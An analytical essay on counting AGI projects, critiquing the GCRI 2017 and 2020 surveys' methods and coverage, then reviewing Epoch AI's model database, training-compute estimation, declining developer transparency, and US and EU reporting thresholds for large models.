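Nine projects had identifiable military links. Most were American academic groups with money from DARPA or the Office of Naval Research, and the work was mainly basic science. The exceptions were Soar and Cyc. Cyc is a hand-built store of common-sense facts, and its owner had worked for US defence agencies on problems such as analysing terrorism. Two Chinese brain-research projects were included because they had collaborated with China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences, though the evidence for one was a single co-written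 paper.

The four large projects were OpenAI, Google's DeepMind, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain. The last two were academic brain-simulation projects in Lausanne, Switzerland, both started by the neuroscientist Henry Markram. The smallest projects were hobbies that took up less than one person's working week. The largest had more than 100 times as many staff as the smallest, and none of the 39 newcomers was bigger than medium. There were a few large projects and many tiny ones, so if staff numbers are any guide, capabilities were much less evenly spread than the race model assumes.

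Many of the projects also had people in common. Marcus Hutter, who devised the theoretical system AIXI, was on leave at DeepMind, which was working with OpenAI on safety. Goertzel led both SingularityNET and the open-source project OpenCog. Fitzgerald and colleagues took this as evidence of a community with shared goals, though they noted that the newcomers had fewer such ties.

### Clusters by goal and safety

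Fitzgerald and colleagues identified three clusters of projects by looking at several attributes together. The first consists of companies that aim to benefit humanity and are active on safety. The second consists of academic projects that aim to advance knowledge and show no engagement with safety, and it includes most of the American groups with military funding. They describe the third, which appeared only in the 2020 survey, as small private companies that have a mixture of goals and are not active on safety.

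A project's stated goals are strongly linked to the type of institution running it. Twelve of the 15 academic projects stated intellectualist goals, while 26 of the 45 corporate projects stated humanitarian ones. This is roughly what one would expect, since professors write for other researchers and companies for customers, recruits and investors.

The link between institutions and safety is much weaker than the clusters suggest. If "active" and "moderate" both count as engagement, 19 of the 42 purely corporate projects were engaged with safety (45%), compared with 5 of the 13 purely academic ones (38%). One more engaged academic project would have closed the gap. Goals are a slightly better guide. Of the 20 projects with purely humanitarian goals, 11 were engaged (55%), compared with 4 of the 11 with purely intellectualist goals (36%). These numbers are small, though, and a project that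 advertises its concern for humanity is also more likely to advertise its concern for safety.

Of the 72 projects, 38 had no identifiable position on safety, and only four dismissed the subject outright. Fitzgerald and colleagues conclude that neglect of safety was widespread, but concede that some projects may have worked on it without publishing anything. The silence is unsurprising for the smallest projects, since someone working on AGI at weekends may not have a safety policy or realistically expect to need one.

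### Where the coding is weak

The figure for profit is the least believable in the survey. Only three projects stated it as a goal, although 45 were at for-profit corporations. The Swiss company NNAISENSE invited visitors to its website to discuss "how we can automate your business", but its only recorded goal is intellectualist. Three companies explicitly rejected profit as a goal, but most didn't mention it. No project said it wanted AGI for military advantage or for the personal benefit of its builders either, though a project with one of those goals would be unlikely to say so.

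The authors had to make some fine distinctions even when projects stated their goals explicitly. A company called AGi3 said it had a "long-term goal of developing and commercializing" AGI, and they coded this as profit. Another, New Sapience, planned to sell AGI to businesses and consumers and license it to others, which they considered insufficient for that code. DeepMind mentioned climate change, which could have made its goals ecocentric, but the passage was about helping humanity, so they coded it as humanitarian. They advise readers to treat the results on goals more loosely than the rest.

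Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest that broad agreement on humanitarian goals could reduce the desire to compete. But as they acknowledge, two projects that promise to benefit humanity can disagree about what this involves. One might mean prosperity and the other freedom. A project's leaders can also sincerely want to benefit humanity and believe that only they can be trusted to do it, so a mission statement is very weak evidence of how they would feel if another project built AGI first.

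The safety categories have a similar problem, because "active" covers very different attitudes. OpenAI counted as active because it made safe AGI part of its mission and collaborated with DeepMind on safety research. Susaro, a tiny company, also counted as active. Its website promised that its systems would be "virtually impossible" to make unfriendly, and its founder, Richard Loosemore, had called a class of AGI doomsday scenarios "logically incoherent". Under the rules, a project that was both active and dismissive counted as active. To find out how many projects took the danger seriously, a reader would need to go through the 18 entries one at a time.

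Military links are "unspecified" for 61 of the 72 projects, or 85%. Only two projects got a firm "no": AERA, an Icelandic project whose leader criticises military AI, and the Human Brain Project, whose European Union funding limited it to civil purposes. Some of the 61 may still have had military links. According to the survey, many of them probably had none, which seems right, but this is inferred from the kind of work the projects did and the institutions they were in. The label also depends heavily on whether a parent company's work counts as the project's. Uber was working with the US Army Research Laboratory on a flying taxi, yet Uber AI Labs is "unspecified".

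The count of countries is just as sensitive to definitions. ACT-R's website named 110 collaborating institutions in 19 countries, but the list included people who had moved on, and the authors could not confirm any active partner, so they gave ACT-R no partner countries. The Human Brain Project alone accounts for 19 countries. The total of 37 would rise if co-writing a paper counted as partnership, adding countries such as Morocco, Sri Lanka and Zimbabwe. The number of lead countries, 23, is more reliable.

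Fitzgerald and colleagues used size as a rough guide to which projects were most capable of building AGI. They warn that it may be misleading, since capability also depends on talent, money, computing power, management and whether the technical approach works. Hardly any of this information was public. Blue Brain and OpenAI were in the same category by headcount, even though Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI. In 2020, that investment was a better indication of the likely winner than the number of staff.

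The 2020 survey acknowledges how much depended on its authors' judgement, and calls its results "one take" on the field. It changed 46 entries for projects from the 2017 survey: 22 because the project itself had changed, 18 because of new coding rules, and six to correct mistakes or oversights in 2017.

### The policy conclusions

Baum's main conclusion in 2017 was that a fairly small group of friendly governments could regulate most of the field, because almost all the projects, including all the larger ones, were in the United States or an allied country. Fitzgerald and colleagues reached the same view in 2020. Two of the four large projects they counted were in Switzerland, which is neutral, but this hardly affects the argument.

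They were also relaxed about China. Nine projects had some Chinese involvement, and six of those also involved the United States, which suggested to them that the relationship was "more cooperative than competitive". That view has aged badly, since the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and governments on both sides now treat AI as a contest.

Open-source code complicates the case for regulation by a few governments. If 33 projects publish at least some of their code, people in any country can build on it, regardless of the laws where those projects are based. The seriousness of this problem depends on what the code can do, but the survey records the same "yes" for a complete system as for a minor tool. OpenAI counts as open-source, for example, although in 2020 it offered its newest language model, GPT-3, only through an interface it controlled.

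The type of institution affects which rules would work. For academic projects, Baum favoured review boards like those that already vet research on human subjects, an idea he took from Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox. By 2020 academic projects made up a smaller share of the total, and the 2020 survey put more emphasis on companies, recommending government regulation along with pressure from within the companies, including from employees.

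They thought much would depend on "profit-R&D synergy", where long-term research on AGI also makes money in the short term. Where this exists, companies will invest more in AGI and fight harder against restrictions. In 2020 they saw hints of it, but nothing on the scale found elsewhere in AI. The success of ChatGPT two years later made the synergy very strong for the companies that were already the largest. Profit-R&D synergy may be the most useful idea in the survey, because it explains in advance why voluntary restraint would become harder.

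Because the biggest projects were so much bigger than the rest, the authors also suggested that policymakers might concentrate on them, though they added that a small, poorly funded group could still get lucky. They found no large government project, so they expected governments to act mainly as regulators of private work. That expectation relies heavily on the public record, which is least reliable for large government projects.

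### Has anyone counted again?

Nobody appears to have repeated the full count since 2020, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) itself would struggle to do so. According to its *2024 Annual Report*, its core team had shrunk from a peak of five people in 2021 and 2022 to Baum alone. The institute had considered closing. Its five publications that year included a survey of scientists about the origins of COVID-19 and a paper on whether language models could take over the world, but no new list of AGI projects.

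The closest thing to a successor is *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022), which describes work at some 30 organisations, all of them Chinese. The team, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, read hundreds of documents in Chinese, which the GCRI researchers had not attempted. The team chose organisations by professional standing, achievements, published research and stated intentions, and calls the result a "seed list" for later researchers to extend.

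Hannas and colleagues include a much wider range of work than GCRI does, so the gap between their 30 and GCRI's five does not mean that GCRI missed 25. They reject the term "AGI" as too closely tied to human intelligence and prefer "general AI", meaning broadly capable software that can cope with new situations. They also include research on connecting brains to computers, which they see as another possible route to general AI.

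Still, the two lists disagree in at least one case. Fitzgerald and colleagues searched carefully for an AGI project at the Chinese technology company Alibaba and found none. In June 2021, according to Hannas and colleagues, Alibaba's research academy announced a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a neural network learns) that was meant to become the world's leading AGI model. Alibaba may have changed its plans in the months between, or it may already have been discussing such plans in Chinese at the time of the search. A count made once every three years can't show which happened. Hannas and colleagues wanted to replace such counts with a "watchboard", a database that analysts would update continually as new evidence appeared.

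Other lists cover only the best-known companies. Aguirre, in *Who's Involved?*, names those that have said explicitly that they intend to build AGI, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Anthropic is an awkward case because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term "AGI" and talks about "powerful AI" instead. Under GCRI's exception for deep learning, Anthropic's inclusion could have depended on that choice of words.

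*Leading AI companies*, a database that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, gives figures for revenue, funding, staff and computing power. These are much better evidence of capability than GCRI's five size categories. But the database covers only "many of the key players", so a two-person company in Tennessee or Kyiv would not appear in it.

Keenable's *90 new AI labs in five years* (2026) gives a rough idea of what a new census would involve. It reports an automated web search for independent AI laboratories founded since the start of 2022, which found 90, including 25 founded in 2024. The evidence is thin, as 44 of the entries each rest on a single web page, and many of the laboratories may have no interest in AGI. Even so, updating the 2020 survey would mean checking dozens of organisations founded after Fitzgerald and colleagues finished, as well as finding out what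 had become of the original 72.

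## What the two counts missed

In 2017 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute described its count of 45 projects as a lower bound. This was honest but gave little idea of how many projects the count had missed. The 2020 survey by Fitzgerald and colleagues, which had more places to search and three more years of evidence, identified 70 projects that had been active in 2017. The first count therefore covered at most 45 out of 70, or 64%.

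This is a maximum because the second search must have missed projects too. For instance, both searches were mainly in English, so a project that published only in Korean would probably be missing from both lists, and comparing the lists would not reveal it.

### Mostly small companies

Of the 25 projects that the first count missed, 19 had a public presence in 2017, so most of the shortfall came from the limits of the search rather than from secrecy. The other six had no public presence, so a perfect search of public sources that year would have found 64 of the 70 projects, or 91%.

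The omissions were very uneven. This table compares the two lists for 2017, both coded under the 2020 rules.

| Kind of project | Original list | Revised list | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least partly academic | 20 | 21 | 95% |
| At least partly in a private corporation | 11 | 32 | 34% |
| Small | 13 | 28 | 46% |
| Small-medium | 12 | 21 | 57% |
| Medium | 14 | 15 | 93% |
| Medium-large or large | 6 | 6 | 100% |

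Baum relied heavily on journals and conference proceedings, and he found nearly all the professors but only about a third of the private companies. The only medium-sized project he missed was Graphen, a private company led by Ching-Yung Lin. Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that the first survey may have found all the larger projects, which is reassuring for anyone who mainly wants to know which projects lead. But a large project that stayed hidden through 2020 would be missing from both counts, so the 100% applies only to large projects that were publicly known.

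Much of the improvement came from new search channels. Crunchbase, GitHub and a reader's suggestion supplied 26 of the 39 projects that were new to the list in 2020. Only 15 of the 39 had not existed in 2017, so at least 11 of those 26 were projects that the first count had missed. All 14 of the Crunchbase finds were private companies, the group Baum had covered worst. He could have searched Crunchbase and GitHub in 2017, since both already existed.

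### Six projects that nobody could have found

The six invisible projects were Cognitive Science & Solutions, Core AI, DeepBrainz, Mind Simulation, Mindtrace and Olbrain. None was larger than small-medium. Core AI belonged to an Australian company that wanted to build AI companions for long space missions, and Olbrain was an Indian company working on robots. Two former members of the military ran Cognitive Science & Solutions and later published an article on AGI as a possible military technology.

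Fitzgerald and colleagues identified these cases from the gap between a project's stated founding date and the launch of its website. DeepBrainz dated its founding to 2015, but its site appears to have launched in 2019. The gap was about three years for Cognitive Science & Solutions and about one year for Core AI and Olbrain.

Both dates are slightly unreliable. The Internet Archive saves a page only when its software visits, so a site may have launched before its earliest saved copy. The survey cites a copy of Olbrain's site from 7 January 2018, eight weeks after Baum finished his paper. Olbrain may not have been public when he was searching, or the Archive may not have visited its site yet. A founding date is no better, because a company that started in 2015 may have started working on AGI later.

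From these six cases, Fitzgerald and colleagues infer that "approximately 6" active projects might have been hidden in 2020. This is a sensible first guess, but it assumes that projects were hidden at the same rate in both years. The number of private companies listed had grown from 32 to 39, and if hidden projects grew in proportion, there would have been about seven.

A more serious problem is that the six are only the hidden projects that surfaced in time for the second survey. Some start-ups would have failed without ever launching a website. Others would still have been hidden three years later, as DeepBrainz was three years after its founding. If half the projects hidden in 2017 had surfaced by the second search, and the search found all of them, then 12 were hidden in 2017. If a quarter had surfaced, 24 were hidden. Nobody knows the right fraction. It could be close to zero for classified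 programmes, so the estimate of six is an estimate of how many start-ups had yet to put up a website.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Ecologists have a standard method, capture-recapture, for estimating how many animals they have not seen. They catch some, mark them, release them and later catch another batch. The share of the second batch that is marked estimates the share of the whole population caught the first time. Epidemiologists apply the same method to overlapping lists of people.

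It could work for AGI projects in principle. Suppose two researchers each compile a list without consulting the other. Anna finds 40 projects and Ben finds 30, and 20 projects appear on both lists. Anna found 20 of Ben's 30, or two-thirds. If she also found two-thirds of the whole field, the field contains 60 projects:

total = (Anna's list × Ben's list) ÷ overlap = (40 × 30) ÷ 20 = 60

Their lists contain 50 different projects between them, so ten have escaped them both.

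*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* sets out four conditions for this calculation. The lists must be independent, the researcher must match entries correctly, every member of the population must have the same chance of appearing, and nobody may enter or leave between the two counts. Matching is a modest problem for AGI projects because they sometimes change names, as with OpenCog, which was listed as CogPrime in the 2017 survey. Counting only projects active in 2017 removes most of the entries and exits. However, the two counts badly violate the conditions of independence and equal chance of appearing.

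The lists are not independent because Fitzgerald and colleagues started from Baum's list and added to it, so all 45 of his projects are among their 70. The formula therefore gives (45 × 70) ÷ 45 = 70, which would mean that no project is missing, but it would also give 70 if there had been 500 projects.

*Recapture or Precapture* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) describes this mistake in studies of people referred from one agency to another. It compares the mistake to netting some fish, setting part of the catch aside and counting it again in the second sample. Those fish never went back into the water, so counting them again can't help estimate how many others are in the lake.

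Repairing the calculation would require knowing how many of Baum's 45 projects the second search would have found without his list. If it would have found 30 of them, along with the 25 new ones, the estimated total is (45 × 55) ÷ 30, or about 83. If it would have found only 15 of them, the estimate rises to 120. The survey doesn't record this overlap, and the researchers could hardly have known it once they had read Baum's list.

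Better data might not settle the matter. Jones and colleagues tried to estimate how many people in England used heroin, other opiates or crack cocaine in 2009–10, from lists of 192,551 people in treatment, under arrest or on probation. The police and probation services sent some of these people to treatment, so the lists were not independent. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly, but their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. Only outside knowledge of how the agencies dealt with one another could help to choose between them. The uncertainty would be greater with 70 projects than with 192,551 people.

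Future surveyors could at least keep their lists separate, for example by giving Crunchbase to one team and conference proceedings to another, but some dependence would remain. A researcher who publishes in the field's journal probably also speaks at its conference, so those two lists would overlap too much and make the estimated total too low. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes the same error for hospital records and disease registers. Crunchbase and GitHub might overlap too little, which would inflate the total, because a company that guards its code may have a business profile but nothing on GitHub.

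Secret projects don't come close to meeting the condition that everyone has the same chance of appearing. *Novel Approaches for Estimating Female Sex Worker Population Size*, which used the method in South Sudan, warns that its researchers were less likely to encounter women who worked from home. Those women were only harder to find, but a well-run secret project has almost no chance of appearing on any public list. If 20 such projects are added to the example of Anna and Ben, their lists stay the same and the formula still gives 60, but the true total is now 80. A third or fourth public list would not help, because the secret projects would be missing from those too.

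### Was any military trying to build AGI?

Some of the survey's gaps came from deliberate choices, such as relying on public sources and excluding secret military programmes. These limits are reasonable for a small team at a think tank, but they restrict the conclusions the data can support.

In the body of the survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues report that no military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, but note that such work may be classified. The executive summary is less careful and takes the absence of large government projects to suggest that no government was aggressively pursuing AGI for strategic advantage. On the institute's web page, Fitzgerald and colleagues more carefully report "no indication" of such work.

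The difference matters because a search of public sources would probably find nothing whether or not a secret programme existed. Suppose that before reading the survey, someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a military is secretly trying to build AGI. Suppose also that a search like this one would miss such a programme 95% of the time. Learning that the search found nothing should lower that person's estimate from 10% to about 9.5%.

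The second look at 2017 adds very little about military projects. The original and revised lists for that year each contain ten projects with identifiable military links, so none of the 25 missed projects had one. But many of those 25 came from a directory of start-ups and a code-sharing site, where a classified programme is unlikely to appear.

Fitzgerald and colleagues also argue that, because eight of the nine military-linked projects of 2020 stated intellectual goals, the evidence suggests that the researchers' own interests were driving the work and that the military's role was limited. This is probably true of those eight. However, the survey could include them only because they published, and projects that publish tend to be academic, so it provides little evidence about what a defence ministry would do in private.

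The survey mentions two DARPA programmes that might be early steps towards AGI. One, µBRAIN, concerned computing modelled on the brain, and the other, CREATE, concerned autonomous systems. AGI was not a stated goal of either. A military could fund most parts of an AGI project this way without anyone calling it one, and the survey's inclusion rule would leave it out.

The claim may still have been correct in 2020. Governments showed little interest in AGI at the time, and the organisers of a series of White House events on AI under President Obama had avoided the subject. This is a reason to doubt that militaries wanted such a programme, but it comes from outside the survey's data. Testing the claim properly would take other evidence, such as budgets, equipment purchases and the movements of researchers.

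Large companies raise a milder version of the same problem. Fitzgerald and colleagues searched carefully for AGI projects at Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter. They found none, even at Salesforce, whose chief scientist, Richard Socher, reportedly hoped to build AGI. They acknowledged that Apple has a reputation for secrecy and might have been working on AGI, so finding nothing at such a company is weak evidence that it had no project.

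### Projects with nothing behind the label

A survey can also include too many projects. The searches that found the missing start-ups also produced the 39 entries that were AGI projects in name only. Of these, 31 came from GitHub, almost three for each of the 11 real projects found there.

Many of the entries were never meant to be AGI projects. GitHub lets programmers attach topic labels to their work, and some had attached "AGI" to reading lists, a student's thesis or a personal blog. Three entries belonged to one man, Jordan Bennett, who had legally changed his name to "God" and believed that the purpose of human life was to build AGI. The Pegasus project apparently used "general" to mean that its voice assistant could do several household jobs.

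The commercial entries look more deliberate. Three companies on Crunchbase, working in medicine, investment and business software, described themselves in similar terms as combining "cognitive computing" with AGI, and none had a working website. Fitzgerald and colleagues suspect that some of these projects used the term to attract attention, perhaps from search engines, but concede that a few may have been doing real AGI work that left no public evidence.

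The 39 and the 72 were sometimes hard to tell apart. A company called AI Machine claimed that its assistant, Lisa, was true AGI, but Fitzgerald and colleagues classed the label as empty. Kimera, with an assistant called Nigel, made the main list. It had announced "the first commercially deployable artificial general intelligence technology" in 2016 and also issued its own cryptocurrency. The survey lists project-origin, an artificial-life simulator, in two sets of exclusions, with a different explanation in each.

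These judgements affect the coverage figure, because the 64% is correct only if all 70 projects were real. If ten of the 25 additions were empty labels, the first count included 45 of 60 projects, or 75%. Some of the additions probably were empty, since most were small companies with little information available. The 64% is best read as a rough estimate of the share of self-described AGI projects that Baum found, and it is a less reliable measure of how much serious work he missed.

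### The deep-learning exclusion in hindsight

The most consequential omission was the deliberate exclusion of deep-learning groups that did not say they were trying to build AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues said they left these groups out because there were so many of them and because experts disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI at all.

Researchers did disagree in 2020 about whether deep learning could lead to AGI. *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (Marcus, 2018) had warned that the technique might be "approaching a wall". Pei Wang and Claes Strannegård, who both led projects on the list that took different approaches, were also sceptical, but Paul Christiano had argued that deep learning could be extended into AGI. The survey didn't take a position, but warned that if deep learning did lead to AGI, the field would look "substantially different" from the one it had described.

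The most capable and general AI systems of 2026 were built with deep learning, and no cognitive architecture in the survey has come close to them. Anyone who used it in 2020 to guess who would build such systems would have found the right companies, but mixed in with dozens of projects that turned out not to matter much.

The rule included OpenAI and DeepMind because both openly said they wanted to build AGI. Its clearest failure was omitting Google Brain, whose work was narrow AI by the survey's standards. Researchers from Google Brain and other parts of Google had already published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models, in 2017. Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind in 2023.

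The practical objection to including all deep learning was sound, since a list of thousands of groups would have been useless. A better solution would have been to include every deep-learning group above a certain size or budget, whatever it said about its aims. Compiling the list already involved checking seven large companies one by one, so this would not have taken much more work. It would also have made the list less dependent on who chose to use the word "AGI".

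### Was there "little change"?

After allowing for the better search, Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that there had been "little change" in the field between 2017 and 2020. The number of projects rose only from 70 to 78, even when the 2020 total includes their guess of six invisible projects.

The three-year window for counting a project as active made change harder to see, since a project that closed in January 2018 would count in both years. Even so, 13 of the 70 projects, nearly a fifth, no longer counted as active at the second count three years later.

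The bigger problem is that the survey recorded countries, goals, institutions and approximate staff numbers, while the important changes were in money, computing power and what the systems could do. OpenAI's largest language model had 117 million parameters in 2018. GPT-3 had 175 billion, about 1,500 times as many. OpenAI began offering it to outside developers in June 2020, the same month Fitzgerald and colleagues began their main data collection. Their entry for OpenAI records one major change since 2017, the creation of a profit-making arm to raise money. But both surveys listed OpenAI's size as "large", because that was already the top category.

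## After 2020: databases and legal registers of models

Lists of projects became less useful after 2020, as a few companies pulled ahead by training ever larger neural networks. Researchers who wanted to follow these companies began to list trained models instead. A model has a name, a release date and test scores, so researchers can list it without deciding whether its makers are sincere about pursuing AGI.

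The largest public list of this kind is Epoch AI's models database. Epoch AI, a nonprofit founded in 2021, first compiled it for a study of how training compute had grown over the history of machine learning. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is a rough guide to how capable the model will be, and outsiders can often estimate it. US federal, EU, California and New York lawmakers later used training compute to decide which developers have to report to them.

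### What gets into the database

Epoch AI includes a model if reliable documentation shows that it exists and is relevant to machine learning, if some part of it learns, and if somebody has trained it. Cyc would probably not qualify, because its developers wrote its facts by hand instead of training it. Google Brain's models qualify easily, although the 2020 survey left the laboratory out. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which relies on Epoch AI's data, credits Google and DeepMind with a combined 191 notable models since 2014, more than twice as many as any other organisation.

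The database had 3,545 models in June 2026 and 3,731 by November. Epoch AI marks 1,128 of them, or 30%, as notable. A model can earn this label in several ways:

- more than 5,000 academic citations
- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance of its time on a recognised test
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 prices, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
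- historical significance, or similar importance in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff

The number of models counted depends on which definition is used. The citation threshold on the front page of Epoch AI's database, for example, is 1,000 rather than 5,000. *Data on AI Models* (Epoch AI, 2025) defines a "frontier" model as one that ranked in the top ten by training compute when it was released, but the guide to the database's fields uses the top five.

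Epoch AI finds new models through a weekly automated web search and through staff who follow the news, company announcements and benchmark results. It aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but others can take months. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018, and thin for anything before 2010.

A secret model would fail almost every test of notability because it has no citations, public users or published scores. It might have been very expensive, but outsiders wouldn't know. It would also fail the basic documentation requirement, so the database cannot include it until someone discloses information about it.

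Epoch AI's database has a category for unreleased models. The internal model that OpenAI credited with its Navier–Stokes proof would presumably qualify, though most of its fields would be blank. Dates are also a problem because Epoch AI records when a developer published, announced or released a model, not when training finished, so GPT-4 appears under its launch date.

### Which fields are empty

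The database is nearly complete on who made each model and when it appeared, but much less so on how they made it.

| Field | Share of the 3,731 models with an entry |
|---|---|
| Publication date | Nearly 100% |
| Organisation | 98% |
| Number of parameters | 64% |
| Training compute | 38% |
| Type of chip | 32% |
| Number of chips | 23% |
| Training time | 15% |
| Cost of training compute | 6% |
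| Share of the chips' capacity put to use | 1–2% |

Secrecy explains only some of the gaps. Many of these models are old or obscure, and their makers may not have thought the number of chips worth recording. But the 38% for training compute overstates how much developers disclosed, because it includes Epoch AI's own estimates as well as figures that developers reported.

Even a complete row would leave out a lot of work. Epoch AI's "training compute" covers only the final run that produces a model, not the experiments before it. Epoch thinks OpenAI used less compute on GPT-5's final run than on GPT-4.5's, but probably more on developing GPT-5 as a whole. A company could spend most of its computing budget on research that no database records.

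### Estimating a number that nobody has published

Epoch AI has two main ways to estimate training compute, one based on the model and its data and the other on the chips used to train it. Llama 2 70B, a language model Meta released in 2023, shows how they work because Meta published enough information to try both.

The model has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, so the total is six operations per parameter for each token:

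6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ operations

For the second method, Meta reported 1,720,320 hours of work on Nvidia's A100 chips. An A100 can perform at most about 312 trillion operations per second, but chips spend a lot of time waiting for data, so Epoch AI assumes that they achieved 40% of this:

1,720,320 hours × 3,600 seconds × 312 trillion × 0.4 = 7.7 × 10²³ operations

The two answers are within 10% of each other, which is very close for this kind of work. But the calculation requires either the sizes of the model and its training data or the number of chip-hours, and the leading companies now tend to withhold all of these.

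When neither method is possible, Epoch AI can estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores. It uses models whose compute is known to fit a curve relating compute to scores on each benchmark, then reads off how much compute would normally produce the new model's scores. When Epoch AI tested this on some well-documented models with the true figures hidden, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, for instance, used 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10²⁵, which would have wrongly put it above the European Union's legal threshold of 10²⁵.

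This approach becomes less accurate as the field advances. Newer training methods extract more ability from the same compute, so the old curve overestimates the compute used to train a new model. "Reasoning" models also raise their scores by doing more computation when they answer, and Epoch AI does not use the method on them. The method also does not work for a model that nobody outside the company has tested.

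Some estimates rest on remarks by executives. Epoch AI used Anthropic's comments that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to derive a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, nearly a factor of ten. For xAI's Grok 4, Epoch AI started from what was known about Grok 3 and assumed how much xAI had scaled up. It estimated 246 million H100 chip-hours, a cost of $490 million and emissions equivalent to about 150,000 tons of carbon dioxide. Stanford HAI estimates 72,816 tons for the same model, less than half as much.

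The database labels an estimate "confident" if the true figure is probably within a factor of three, "likely" if it is probably within a factor of ten, and "speculative" if it is probably within a factor of about 30. People tend to drop these labels when they turn the estimates into a chart or a headline.

Epoch AI's list of the largest models is partly guesswork. It includes 33 publicly disclosed models, up to mid-2025, that had probably used at least 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI rated nine of the estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. Only one, for Inflection-2, came directly from a figure in the developer's announcement. Another 22 models were probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI could not rule them out.

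### Are companies disclosing less?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 questions about the large, general-purpose models they build, covering subjects such as training data, compute, risks and who uses the models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41, close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

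The fall is partly due to changes in the method. The index had new questions in 2025 and stricter standards for some old ones. It also assessed four companies for the first time, and they all scored badly. Without them, the average would have been about 49.

The actions of particular companies are better evidence of a real decline. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company with one of the highest scores, disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10²³ operations to train its model, but Wan and colleagues found that it no longer disclosed the figure in 2025. Meta's score halved. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to the project's own web page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model itself, such as its size and design.

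The AI Index has similar findings. Of the 95 notable models it counted for 2025, 80 were released without their training code and four with open-source code. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, training data size or training length for several of their most resource-intensive systems. It concludes that the most capable models are now the least transparent. It also warns that it cannot fully substantiate comparisons of American and Chinese training compute because the American developers have not reported theirs, which makes it harder to tell which country is ahead and by how much.

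The count of notable models fell too, from 119 in 2023 to 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025. This is weak evidence that fewer notable models were released, because Epoch AI keeps adding older models as it finds them, and Stanford HAI says the data is "not a census".

### The American reporting duty of 2023

Governments can require companies to report figures that Epoch AI has to estimate. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intention to develop, powerful general-purpose models with potentially dangerous uses (Federal Register, 2023). Until the department set its own thresholds, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the data was mainly biological sequences.

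The duty began with training rather than release. A company had to report its planned training runs, who held the finished model's parameters, how it protected them from theft, and the results of its safety tests. The owner of any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second had to report its location and capacity. A cluster running at exactly that speed would need 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. At the 30–50% utilisation that Epoch AI considers typical, a cluster with that maximum would need between three and six weeks.

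The order also directed the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models that could aid cyberattacks. Most registers don't include this kind of reporting by suppliers. Under such rules, a developer that wanted to stay hidden would have needed its supplier to stay silent too.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as likely developers. The survey could fill in details about known companies but was a poor way to find unknown ones. In September the department proposed a permanent system that would make developers responsible for reporting. The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) would require any American person or organisation above the thresholds to notify the department every quarter, including about activities planned for the next six months.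 After a notification, a developer with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven more quarters.

The proposed rule did not exempt research, non-profits or models kept inside a company. It did not explicitly exempt military contractors either, though it covered people and organisations rather than the government itself. The public would not have seen any of the reports, because the law under which the department collected them treats such information as confidential.

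The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds and, citing Epoch AI's research, said that almost no existing model had used 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was high enough to miss some leading models for years. Epoch AI's low-precision estimate for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025, is 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The number of models above the threshold should grow quickly, though, and Epoch AI projects tens to hundreds by 2030.

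The register best suited to finding unreleased models lasted less than 15 months. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, when the quarterly system was still only a proposal.

### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold if it has similar capabilities or reach. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Because companies plan large training runs well in advance, notice can be due before training ends.

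The Commission sees the technical details, and the Act requires it to publish a list of the models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The duties on developers began to apply in August 2025, but the Act sets no date for the first edition of the list. A complete list could help outsiders settle most of the 22 cases that Epoch AI could not resolve, even if it gave only names.

The Act's exemptions matter for hidden work. It does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, models developed solely for scientific research, or research and testing before a model goes on the market. According to an explanatory passage, the duties on models should also not apply to a model used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company may therefore have to declare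 a model during training if it plans to sell it in Europe, but it has a good argument for not declaring one it intends to keep in the laboratory.

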